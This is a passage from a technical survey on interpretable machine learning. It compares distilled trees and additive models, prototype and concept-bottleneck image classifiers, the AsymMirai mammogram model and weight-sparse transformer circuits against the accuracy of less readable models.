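Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. They then pruned every split that had no training cases on one side. The table gives the number of leaves when the algorithm minimises depth.

| Data set | Whole forest | Exact tree | Pruned tree | Accuracy before and after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
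| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3%, 94.6% |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 31 | 66.0%, 66.0% |
| FICO | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7%, 69.7% |
| Average of six | 51 | 567 | 33 | 80.4%, 80.3% |

Minimising the number of leaves instead still left an average of 227. Most of the exact tree's leaves reproduce the forest's votes in regions with no training data. A full description of the forest has to include those leaves, since a future case might fall there, but a tree meant only to replace the forest can usually drop them, as the accuracy column shows. Even then, 33 leaves is a lot for a copy of such a small forest. The conversion time also grows exponentially with the number of features.

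One compromise is to summarise a forest with a few trees. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel and colleagues (2026) found that fidelity and accuracy generally improved with more trees. But a person then has to read several trees and combine their predictions.

### Copying networks into curves

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive models with one curve per feature to copy neural networks with two layers of 512 units. The students learned to match the networks' scores, or their log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes.

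| Data set | Measure | Network | Additive student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bike rentals | RMSE | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Loan risk scores | RMSE | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Telescope signals | AUC | 0.941 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia deaths | AUC | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| FICO credit | AUC | 0.794 | 0.794 |

The students matched their teachers on the two noisy problems about people but did much worse than them on bike rentals. GAMs trained directly on such data show a similar pattern. Adding terms for pairs of features reduced the bike error to 0.60, so a large part of the gap came from using only single-feature curves.

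Tan and colleagues mainly wanted to use the students to describe the networks. To test whether a student could do this, they added 1 to the bike outcome wherever humidity was between 55 and 65 and retrained the network. The new student's humidity curve had a bump of the right size in that range. On the FICO data, the curves showed that the network followed the expected direction for every feature but one of the 16, the number of months since a person last opened a credit account. When Tan and colleagues varied that feature in the network itself, the prediction did move the wrong way for 70% of people. A lender could use such a student to find faults worth checking, even without trusting every curve.

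The bike student describes the network much less accurately. Its predictions typically differed from the network's by 0.92, more than twice the network's own error. The network had learned that the effect of the hour depends on the type of day, which a single curve can't show.

### Borrowing only the interactions

TabDistill, which Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* in April 2026, takes less from the teacher. An EBM needs to know which features to combine, and TabDistill gets the answer from TabPFN:

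1. Fit TabPFN to the table.
2. For each row, hide different sets of features and record how TabPFN's prediction changes. The experiments allowed 500 such queries.
3. Approximate these changes with a short sum of terms for groups of up to three features, and pick out the important groups.
4. Count how often each group appears across all the rows, and keep the most frequent ones.
5. Add those groups as terms in an EBM, and fit the EBM to the real outcomes.

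The EBM isn't trained on TabPFN's predictions, so errors in them can't distort its curves directly. A bad teacher can still lead to a useless interaction term in the EBM, but an analyst can remove the term and check whether accuracy falls.

Jia and colleagues ranked six models by average absolute error on regression tables from PMLB. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM with four TabDistill interactions 2.26, and XGBoost 3.30. A readable model therefore usually beat boosted trees, the reverse of their order in TabArena. The choice of data probably explains this. All of the tables had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features, and PMLB's many artificial problems suit a GAM with a few interactions. Average ranks also don't measure how much the models differ in accuracy.

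The measure of TabPFN's contribution is how much TabDistill improves on FAST, the EBM's usual shortcut for choosing pairs. Jia and colleagues ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, seven of which were versions of TabDistill. With one interaction, TabDistill's average rank for absolute error was 1.82 and FAST's was 3.56. With eight, the ranks were closer, at 4.23 and 4.91, and FAST was slightly ahead on AUC for classification tables at five and six interactions. TabPFN therefore seems most useful when the analyst wants only one or two interactions, which is also when the EBM is easiest to read.

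TabDistill can also find groups of three features, which FAST can't. For used Fiat 500 prices, it found a combination of longitude, latitude and model type, because the geographical pattern differed between sport and other models. With only nine features, however, an analyst may not need a teacher to find pairs, because there are just 36 and each can be tried in an EBM.

### Was the teacher needed?

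If a student beats a greedy tree, the teacher may have helped, or the greedy tree may have been a weak baseline. The best way to check is to train the same class of model directly on the real outcomes with a strong optimiser. Results from earlier sections allow a rough version of this comparison.

| Problem | Student | Same class trained directly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FICO, single tree | 69.7%, 16 leaves | about 72%, 7 leaves |
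| COMPAS, single tree | 66.0%, 31 leaves | 68.9%, 7 leaves |
| Pneumonia, curves only | AUC 0.822 | AUC 0.854 |
| Bike rentals, curves only | RMSE about 98 | RMSE 99.8 |

The bike figure assumes that Tan and colleagues measured rentals in hundreds, which is consistent with other errors reported on these data. The results in each row come from different studies, with different splits and data preparation, so differences of a point or two mean little. Vidal and colleagues' small forests were also weak teachers. Still, the table shows no sign that a teacher helped. In the pneumonia case it may have hurt accuracy, because the network's AUC of 0.822 was lower than the 0.843 that Caruana and colleagues reported for logistic regression.

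For trees, there is also a theoretical reason to prefer direct training. McTavish and colleagues prove that if their search uses a tree ensemble as its guide, the resulting tree does at least as well as any exact copy of that ensemble on training error plus a penalty for each leaf. The guarantee doesn't extend to test accuracy, but an analyst who has an ensemble can use it to speed up a direct search instead of copying its predictions.

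Mairhöfer and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by using the same greedy algorithm to fit one tree to a forest's predictions and another to real outcomes. On simulated digits with 200 training rows, the tree that copied the forest did better when every column was relevant, but the tree fitted to real outcomes did better when 17 columns were irrelevant. They neither tuned nor pruned the trees, so better fitting might change which one does better.

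The case for using a teacher is strongest when the teacher performs well and brings in information from outside the table, as a pretrained foundation model does. In Tanna and colleagues' study of health data, the average AUC over 16 tables was 0.853 for LightGBM with fixed settings and up to 0.865 for LightGBM students that copied a foundation model. Some CatBoost and XGBoost students matched or exceeded their teachers' AUC. However, all of these students were still black boxes. Logistic regression, which is interpretable, reached 0.857 without a teacher, only 0.008 below the best LightGBM student.

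*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports the same group's tests on 153 tables. Boosted trees that copied a foundation model beat a tuned CatBoost on 51% of them. The average gain in AUC was 0.011 on tables with up to 21 features and 0.001 on tables with more. Copying made the student worse when the table had many features and the teacher was less accurate than CatBoost.

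An analyst can test whether a teacher helps on a particular tabular dataset by fitting the same type of interpretable model twice, once to real outcomes and once to the teacher's labels, with the same size limit and optimiser. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that solvers for optimal trees and rule lists can accept a teacher's outputs in place of real outcomes, so the comparison takes little extra work. If the two models are equally accurate on new cases, the directly trained one is the better choice because it cannot have inherited the teacher's mistakes. If the student is clearly more accurate, the teacher was worth training, and the analyst can delete it once the student is in use.

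## Interpretable image classifiers

Frosst and Hinton's soft trees were hard to read because every node weighed all 784 pixels of a digit. Designers of interpretable photo classifiers rarely try to interpret single pixels. They let a deep network turn the image into features, then constrain the last steps so that people can follow how those features lead to a class. A fair test compares the classifier's accuracy with that of the same network without the constraint. The amount of computation before the readable steps also matters, because nobody can follow that part.

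### Comparing patches with stored examples

*This Looks Like That* (2018), by Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs.

An ordinary image network first turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a few hundred numbers. Each of 200 species has ten *prototypes*, which are lists of numbers of the same length. The score for prototype $p$ is

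$$g_p=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 cells and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of about 3.9, and one of 0.31 gives about 1.4. Those are close to the scores in Chen and colleagues' example, where the head of a clay-coloured sparrow matches a prototype of its own species much better than one of a Brewer's sparrow. The last layer adds up the weighted scores for each species, much like a scorecard.

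Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another species. The algorithm then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of that species, which gives people a patch to look at. Finally, it refits the weights of the last layer.

The table shows test accuracy on photographs cropped to the bird.

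| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |

Chen and colleagues correctly report that adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points. But the prototypes helped the two weakest networks and hurt the three strongest. The highest accuracy among the six networks was 82.3% without prototypes and 80.2% with them.

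On cropped photographs, adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, about the same as the best rivals. But combining three ordinary networks would probably raise their accuracy too, and the combined ProtoPNet model has 6,000 prototypes. On uncropped photographs, a similar combination reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best rival.

### Whether the patches look alike to people

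A review of such models, *This looks like what?* (2025), gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by construction. The third depends on the network that turns image patches into numbers, which has about 21 million weights if it is a ResNet-34.

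In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image patches that a ProtoPNet scores as similar also look similar to people. They changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for anyone to notice, and got ProtoPNets to match the prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach. The predicted species stayed correct, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

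Their other experiment involved no deliberate attack. They compressed the photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files and trained on the mixture. When they replaced a compressed test photograph with the original, which looks almost the same to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, but the displayed patches did not show this. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical scans than about birds, because people are much worse at noticing a silly match in a scan. They still think ProtoPNets usually give understandable decisions, and they offer their results as a caution.

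In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. For ProtoTree, a decision tree that checks at each node whether a prototype is present, the correlation between participants' similarity ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. The studies found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. Participants found 73% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions convincing, but also 54% of its wrong ones.

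In a harder task, participants saw the explanations for four candidate species and had to pick the right one. With ProtoPNet, they picked correctly 54.5% of the time on photographs that the model had classified correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. With heat maps from GradCAM, a post-hoc method applied to an ordinary network, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time. This is some evidence against the view that built-in explanations are more useful than those added afterwards. But the comparison is rough, because the participants were not bird experts and Kim and colleagues had to simplify ProtoPNet's explanations considerably.

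### Predicting named concepts first

A patch has no name, so people have to guess what the network found similar about it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoided this by having people name the features in advance. Their model has the form

$$\hat y=f(g(x)),$$

where $g$ is a deep network that turns image $x$ into scores for named concepts, and $f$ predicts the outcome from those scores alone. They tried it on knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and on the same 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

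This form lets people correct the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $f$ adds 0.4 to the severity of arthritis for each grade of bone spur, and that $g$ predicts a grade of 2 where the radiologist sees only a flaw in the image. She sets the grade to 0, and the predicted severity falls by 0.8. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the RMSE from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

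The table shows results without any corrections.

| Model | X-rays (RMSE) | Birds (accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept bottleneck, both stages trained together | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns to predict the concepts | 0.425 | 83.8% |

The bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network on x-rays and 2.4 points worse on birds. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it had the same concept labels to learn from. The bottleneck's lead over that network on x-rays is within the variation between training runs, and its deficit on birds grows to 3.7 points.

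The bottleneck also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network on x-rays. In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, then shuffled the backgrounds in the test photographs. The ordinary network's error rose to 63%, while the bottleneck's was 48%, presumably because many species share a wing colour, so the bottleneck learned to recognise each colour against many backgrounds. A hospital that expects its scans to change over time might value this robustness more than two points of accuracy on a standard test.

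### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no. If the score for "black wings" tends to be 0.90 for crows and 0.97 for ravens, the second stage can tell the two apart even though both have black wings. Researchers call this *leakage*. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that it occurs even when the first stage learns the concepts before anyone has chosen an outcome to predict.

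*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts reveal nothing about the class. A model with fractional concept scores was still highly accurate. Rounding each score to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from uninformative concepts.

An analyst who has concept labels can check for leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the model's concept scores, starting with the concepts least related to the outcome. If the scores predict the outcome better than the true concepts do, they must contain extra information.

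*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not a fault, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. With only 22 of the bird attributes, a bottleneck with very little leakage was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a version with 500 additional unnamed features.

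The larger model also passed the usual tests of a concept model. Because its training penalised errors that remained after all the true concepts were filled in, correcting its concepts still improved its predictions. It recognised the named concepts about as well as the stricter model. For a typical species, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both models. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that nobody has clearly said in what sense such a model is less interpretable, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

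This is a good argument that people can correct the model, but a weaker one that they can interpret it. Five hundred small weights can easily outweigh five large ones together, and the extra 26 points of accuracy came from unnamed features. Someone who reads the 22 concepts often can't tell why the model chose one species over another. But the stricter model is wrong more than half the time, so few people would want to use it just because they can interpret it.

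Other researchers are still trying to remove leakage without losing accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on surplus information in the concept scores. It reports that accuracy then rises with every group of concepts a user corrects, and that the penalised models are more accurate than other concept models. That comparison doesn't show how close they come to the accuracy of an unconstrained network.

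### Concepts from language models

Labelling 112 attributes by hand is expensive. Newer concept models ask a language model to list visual features for each class, then use a vision-language model, which learns to match pictures with text, to score how well each phrase fits an image. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a basic flaw in several of these designs. If $h(x)$ stands for the network's features, $W_c$ for the weights that produce the concept scores, and $W_f$ for the weights that produce the classes, then

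$$W_f\,(W_c\,h(x))=(W_f W_c)\,h(x).$$

The two linear steps are equivalent to a single one, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier on unnamed features, whatever the concepts are called. On 100 classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, such a model exceeded 85% accuracy with random strings of letters as its "concepts" and did equally well with terms from Roman law.

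After Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, replacing the real concepts with random words lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points. The model with real concepts was right about 85% of the time, so the one with random words must still have been right about 60% of the time, while guessing would be right 1% of the time. A lot of information evidently still gets through regardless of what the concepts are called. The researchers regard the added step as solving the problem, though they say their models need further tests for leakage.

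They also used distillation, training the concept model partly to copy a linear classifier on the same features. The table compares the two models.

| Data and underlying network | Concept model | Linear classifier on the same features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 365 types of scene, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 47.3% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 91.3% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, Perception Encoder | 96.1% | 96.6% |

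The choice of vision-language model explains part of this. The first two rows use SAIL and the last uses SigLIP. Using SigLIP would also reduce the ResNet-50 gap on ImageNet to 1.2 points. So with the best components, the gap on these 100 classes is tiny.

Tapli and colleagues reached 81.6% accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. LaBo, a concept model from 2023, had reached 84.0%. Neither figure is accompanied by a result for the same network without concepts. Unconstrained networks passed 90% in 2021, but because they were different networks, the gap only roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost by using concepts.

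### Showing exactly where the evidence is

Other designs aim to show exactly which parts of the image contributed to the prediction, without using named concepts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified a ResNet-50 to examine each small patch separately and add up the evidence for each class. The resulting model, BagNet, ignores how the patches are arranged. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five guesses included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012.

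These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a network could do surprisingly well without using overall shape. The sum over patches is as easy to follow as a GAM, but how the network turns a patch into evidence for "dog" is not. Even the sum may be hard to use in practice. Kim and colleagues showed people four BagNet heat maps and asked which class the model had predicted, a task that only requires finding the map with the most evidence. People were right 50% of the time for birds that the model had classified correctly.

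*B-cos networks* change the basic calculation inside every layer. Instead of the usual weighted sum $w^{\top}x$ of its inputs $x$, a B-cos unit, with the weights $w$ scaled to length 1, computes

$$\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B-1}\; w^{\top}x.$$

If $B$ is 2 and the cosine is 0.5, the output is half what it would otherwise be. A unit therefore gives a strong output only when its input closely resembles its weights, which pushes training towards weights that look like recognisable patterns. For each image, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels, and a person can view those weights as a picture. But the weights differ for every image, and nobody can follow how the layers produce them.

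*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) reports 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet for a B-cos version of ResNet-152 after long training. An ordinary ResNet-152 trained with a similarly modern recipe reaches about 82%, so the B-cos version seems to be about two percentage points less accurate.

### Predicting breast cancer from mammograms

Mirai is a network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over each of the next five years from the four images of a routine mammogram. It passes each image through a ResNet-18, then uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to combine the results. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett et al., 2024), by a team that again included Rudin, investigated what Mirai was relying on.

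They found a clue by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then predicted a low risk every time, even for women with visible lesions, so it had to be using differences between the left and right breasts. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's ResNet-18 but replaces everything after it with a simple comparison:

$$\text{score}=\frac12\sum_{v}\max_{w}\,d(L_{v,w},R_{v,w}).$$

Here $v$ is one of the two camera angles, $w$ is a small window of the image, and $d$ measures how much the network's features differ between the left and right breasts in that window. A red box on the mammogram marks the window with the largest difference.

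The table shows AUCs for women in a data set from Emory University.

| Years ahead | Patients | Mirai | AsymMirai | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 | below 0.001 |

Mirai is almost certainly better than AsymMirai, judging by the p-values from a direct comparison in which both models scored the same women. Donnelly and colleagues call the performance similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. At five years, AsymMirai keeps about three quarters of Mirai's advantage over guessing, which is impressive for such a simple rule but still a real loss. The gap remains even though the outcome is very noisy, which should shrink it.

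The accuracy gap between the interpretable model and Mirai is smaller than the differences in Mirai's accuracy between populations. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, Mirai's concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC, was between 0.76 and 0.81 in test sets from the United States, Sweden and Taiwan. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reported 0.63 among Mexican women. A clinic may therefore learn more from testing either model on its own patients than from published comparisons of the two.

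The red box helps people spot AsymMirai's mistakes. In three women who did not develop cancer, it showed that the model had reacted to a breast implant missing from one image, poor positioning, or harmless calcium deposits. Mirai also gave two of these women high scores but did not show why.

Donnelly and colleagues also report a three-year AUC of 0.92 for 183 women whose red box stayed in nearly the same place from one mammogram to the next. This result is less impressive than it looks because at most five of these women developed cancer, and showing that AsymMirai has an advantage would require Mirai's AUC for the same women.

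The retained ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and AsymMirai inherits its faults. At three years, AsymMirai's AUC was 0.63 for African American women and 0.73 for white women. Mirai had a similar disparity, which Donnelly and colleagues attribute to the small number of African American women in the shared network's training data. They found the disparity by testing each group separately, and reading the comparison step would not have revealed it.

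### Giving the readable part more of the work

Several of these designs have a setting that makes the readable part stricter, usually at some loss of accuracy. Koh and colleagues' bird model was right 80.1% of the time when both stages were trained together and the first passed its raw scores to the second. Accuracy was 77.6% when the first stage passed on probabilities instead, which made corrections more effective, and 76.0% when the second stage was trained only on true attributes. In *B-cos Networks* (2022), raising $B$ made the explanations point more precisely to the right part of the image, but accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 fell from a peak of 93.8% to 92.4%. Hoffmann and colleagues were able to make ProtoPNet's matches more robust, but this also reduced accuracy.

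The x-rays are an exception, since even the strictest concept model had an RMSE of 0.435, no worse than the ordinary network's 0.441. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to grade the knee, so the list leaves out very little. How much accuracy a bottleneck loses seems to depend mostly on what its concepts miss, just as the accuracy of a small model on tabular data depends on the columns.

The x-ray results are therefore enough to establish Rudin's claim that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a vision model without losing accuracy. But it would be too optimistic to expect no loss on a new problem. A loss of two to four points is more typical of the bird results, and the loss can be far larger when the list of concepts is incomplete. The smallest gap on ImageNet photographs came with the strongest underlying network, where the concepts probably contributed little.

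In all of these designs, the unreadable part is much larger than the readable part. The network that finds attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird model has more than 20 million weights, while the readable step from 112 attributes to 200 species has 22,400. Supporters can reply that human experts also leave much of their reasoning unexplained. Chen and colleagues compare ProtoPNet to an ornithologist who points to a wing bar, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes that experts' explanations are sometimes incomplete too.

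The reply is strongest for concepts a second person can check. If a model predicts a bone spur, a radiologist can look at the x-ray and disagree without knowing how the network found it. With a prototype or a red box, she can see where the model found something but has to guess what it was. For a medical problem, being able to check the model this way is a good reason to pay for concept labels, at least on enough images to measure how often the model gets each concept wrong.

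## Interpretable language models and what they cost in performance

Most of the image classifiers above add a short interpretable step to a large uninterpretable network. Most interpretable language models do the same, though a team at OpenAI has tried to make the network itself interpretable.

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. In every layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. The model uses each token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the *loss*, the average of $-\log p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

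### How to measure the penalty

A fair test trains an interpretable model and an ordinary one on the same text, then compares their loss and task scores. The result depends on whether the models are matched on training compute, number of parameters or the compute needed to run them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), for example, compares several concept-based language models built on the same small transformer. The plain version has 4.2 million parameters and the interpretable ones have between 4.9 and 9.8 million, so the largest is 2.3 times the size of the baseline even though they share a transformer.

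Differences in loss look tiny, so it helps to convert them into compute. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, found that the best loss of ordinary models fell with training compute $C$ roughly as $C^{-0.060}$. On that curve, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs

$$1.01^{1/0.060}\approx1.18$$

times the compute to catch up. If its loss is 5% too high, it needs more than twice as much.

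### Transformers with almost all their weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to a large share of the positions, or *channels*, in a token's list. Concepts end up spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on Python code that make this spreading harder by allowing each neuron only a few connections. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

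Even these models are too big to read whole, so the team looked for *circuits*, the parts that are enough for a single task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the search works as follows:

1. Give every *node* an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a token's list.
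2. Freeze each switched-off node at its average value over the training text, so that it carries no information about the current input.
3. Train the switches to lower the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.
5. Count the *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

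At the same pretraining loss, circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense one. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit made task performance collapse, so the model needed those nodes for the task.

Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss, so there is a trade-off between capability and readability. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same reduces both the loss and the size of the circuits, because there are more possible connections to select from during training and each neuron needs fewer of them.

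Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model with similar ability. This is partly because graphics chips do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and these units can't handle scattered nonzero weights efficiently. On Nvidia's H100, they are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but the team doesn't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones or as capable as the leading models.

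They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, which has 175 billion weights. Training GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations. With the same overhead of 100 to 1,000 times, a sparse equivalent would need between $3\times10^{25}$ and $3\times10^{26}$ operations. That is as much as some of the largest training runs of 2025, when GPT-3 was already far behind the best models.

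Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. He doesn't present the work mainly as a way to build models for practical use.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for choosing between single and double quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Understanding it requires knowing how an attention head selects what to copy. The head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, then adds up the earlier tokens' *values*, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query.

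One neuron in the first feed-forward layer has a positive output at any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is nearly constant, so the head attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening mark, and copies the value from there. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative value with a single one.

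As an example with invented numbers, suppose the head gives 95% of its attention to the opening mark and 5% to tokens with a value of zero. If the value at the opening mark is +1 or −1, the last token receives +0.95 or −0.95, which is more than enough to choose the right mark.

Gao and colleagues tested whether the query can be treated as constant by replacing it with a constant throughout the training text. This raised the loss by about a sixth as much as removing the query, so the simplification is good but not perfect. The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine of them. The others presumably matter for other text.

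Another circuit determines whether a nested list needs two closing brackets by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A confirmed prediction is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, but the team chose its three worked examples because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

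### Whether small circuits describe the whole model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though their advantage was less consistent on a third. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour the model did not have.

Drori tested pruning on a nonsense task. After a sentence opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the right answer was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that answered correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. Switching off most of a network evidently changes what the remaining nodes compute, and with enough nodes to choose from, pruning can create a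 new behaviour.

Another test used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The pronoun should match the gender of the first name, but if the two names always differ in gender, choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name works equally well. Drori pruned only on sentences where the names differed in gender. The full model was also right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

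Drori froze switched-off nodes at zero instead of at their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, even the pronoun circuit had around 100 nodes. Drori attributes these results to the pruning method, not the sparse training. The results still weaken the 16-fold figure, since a small circuit is of little use if it doesn't reflect what the model does. The comparison also depends on how well people can read dense models. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons are more useful for this than many researchers had assumed.

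### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single nonzero weights instead of choosing tasks, and asked whether a short rule could describe when each weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found where in the text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions. One rule picks out the words "import" and "from".

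They then tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves a rise of only 0.00004, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. A good rule has to recover at least 75%, and restoring the weight everywhere else may recover at most 25%. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens doesn't count, since it would pass just by being broad.

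The table shows the share of nonzero weights that had a good rule on the text used to write the rules, and the share that reliably had one across ten fresh samples.

| Model | Same text | Ten fresh samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

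Without the fresh samples, one in eight of the dense models' weights would have seemed explainable, nearly all of them by chance. The two story models make the best comparison because they share an architecture and a body of text. The sparse one had over six times the dense one's share of explainable weights.

The absolute rates are less certain, because replacing the language model that writes the rules moved them by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models never changed. The rules depend only on nearby tokens, so they miss any weight that responds to meaning or to text much further back. They also cover only when a weight matters, without describing what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters of a sparse model are explained if one includes the zeros, but zero weights do nothing and need no explanation. For now, at least 85% of the nonzero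 weights have no reliable short description.

### Word senses, concepts and experts

Other designs leave most of the transformer unchanged or change its components. KAN layers, described earlier, are an example of changed components and had no consistent advantage. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey many more designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They call a design intrinsically interpretable only if the readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes what the model writes.

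**Backpack models** give every word in the vocabulary several *sense vectors*, which stand for different aspects of its meaning and are the same in every sentence. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum

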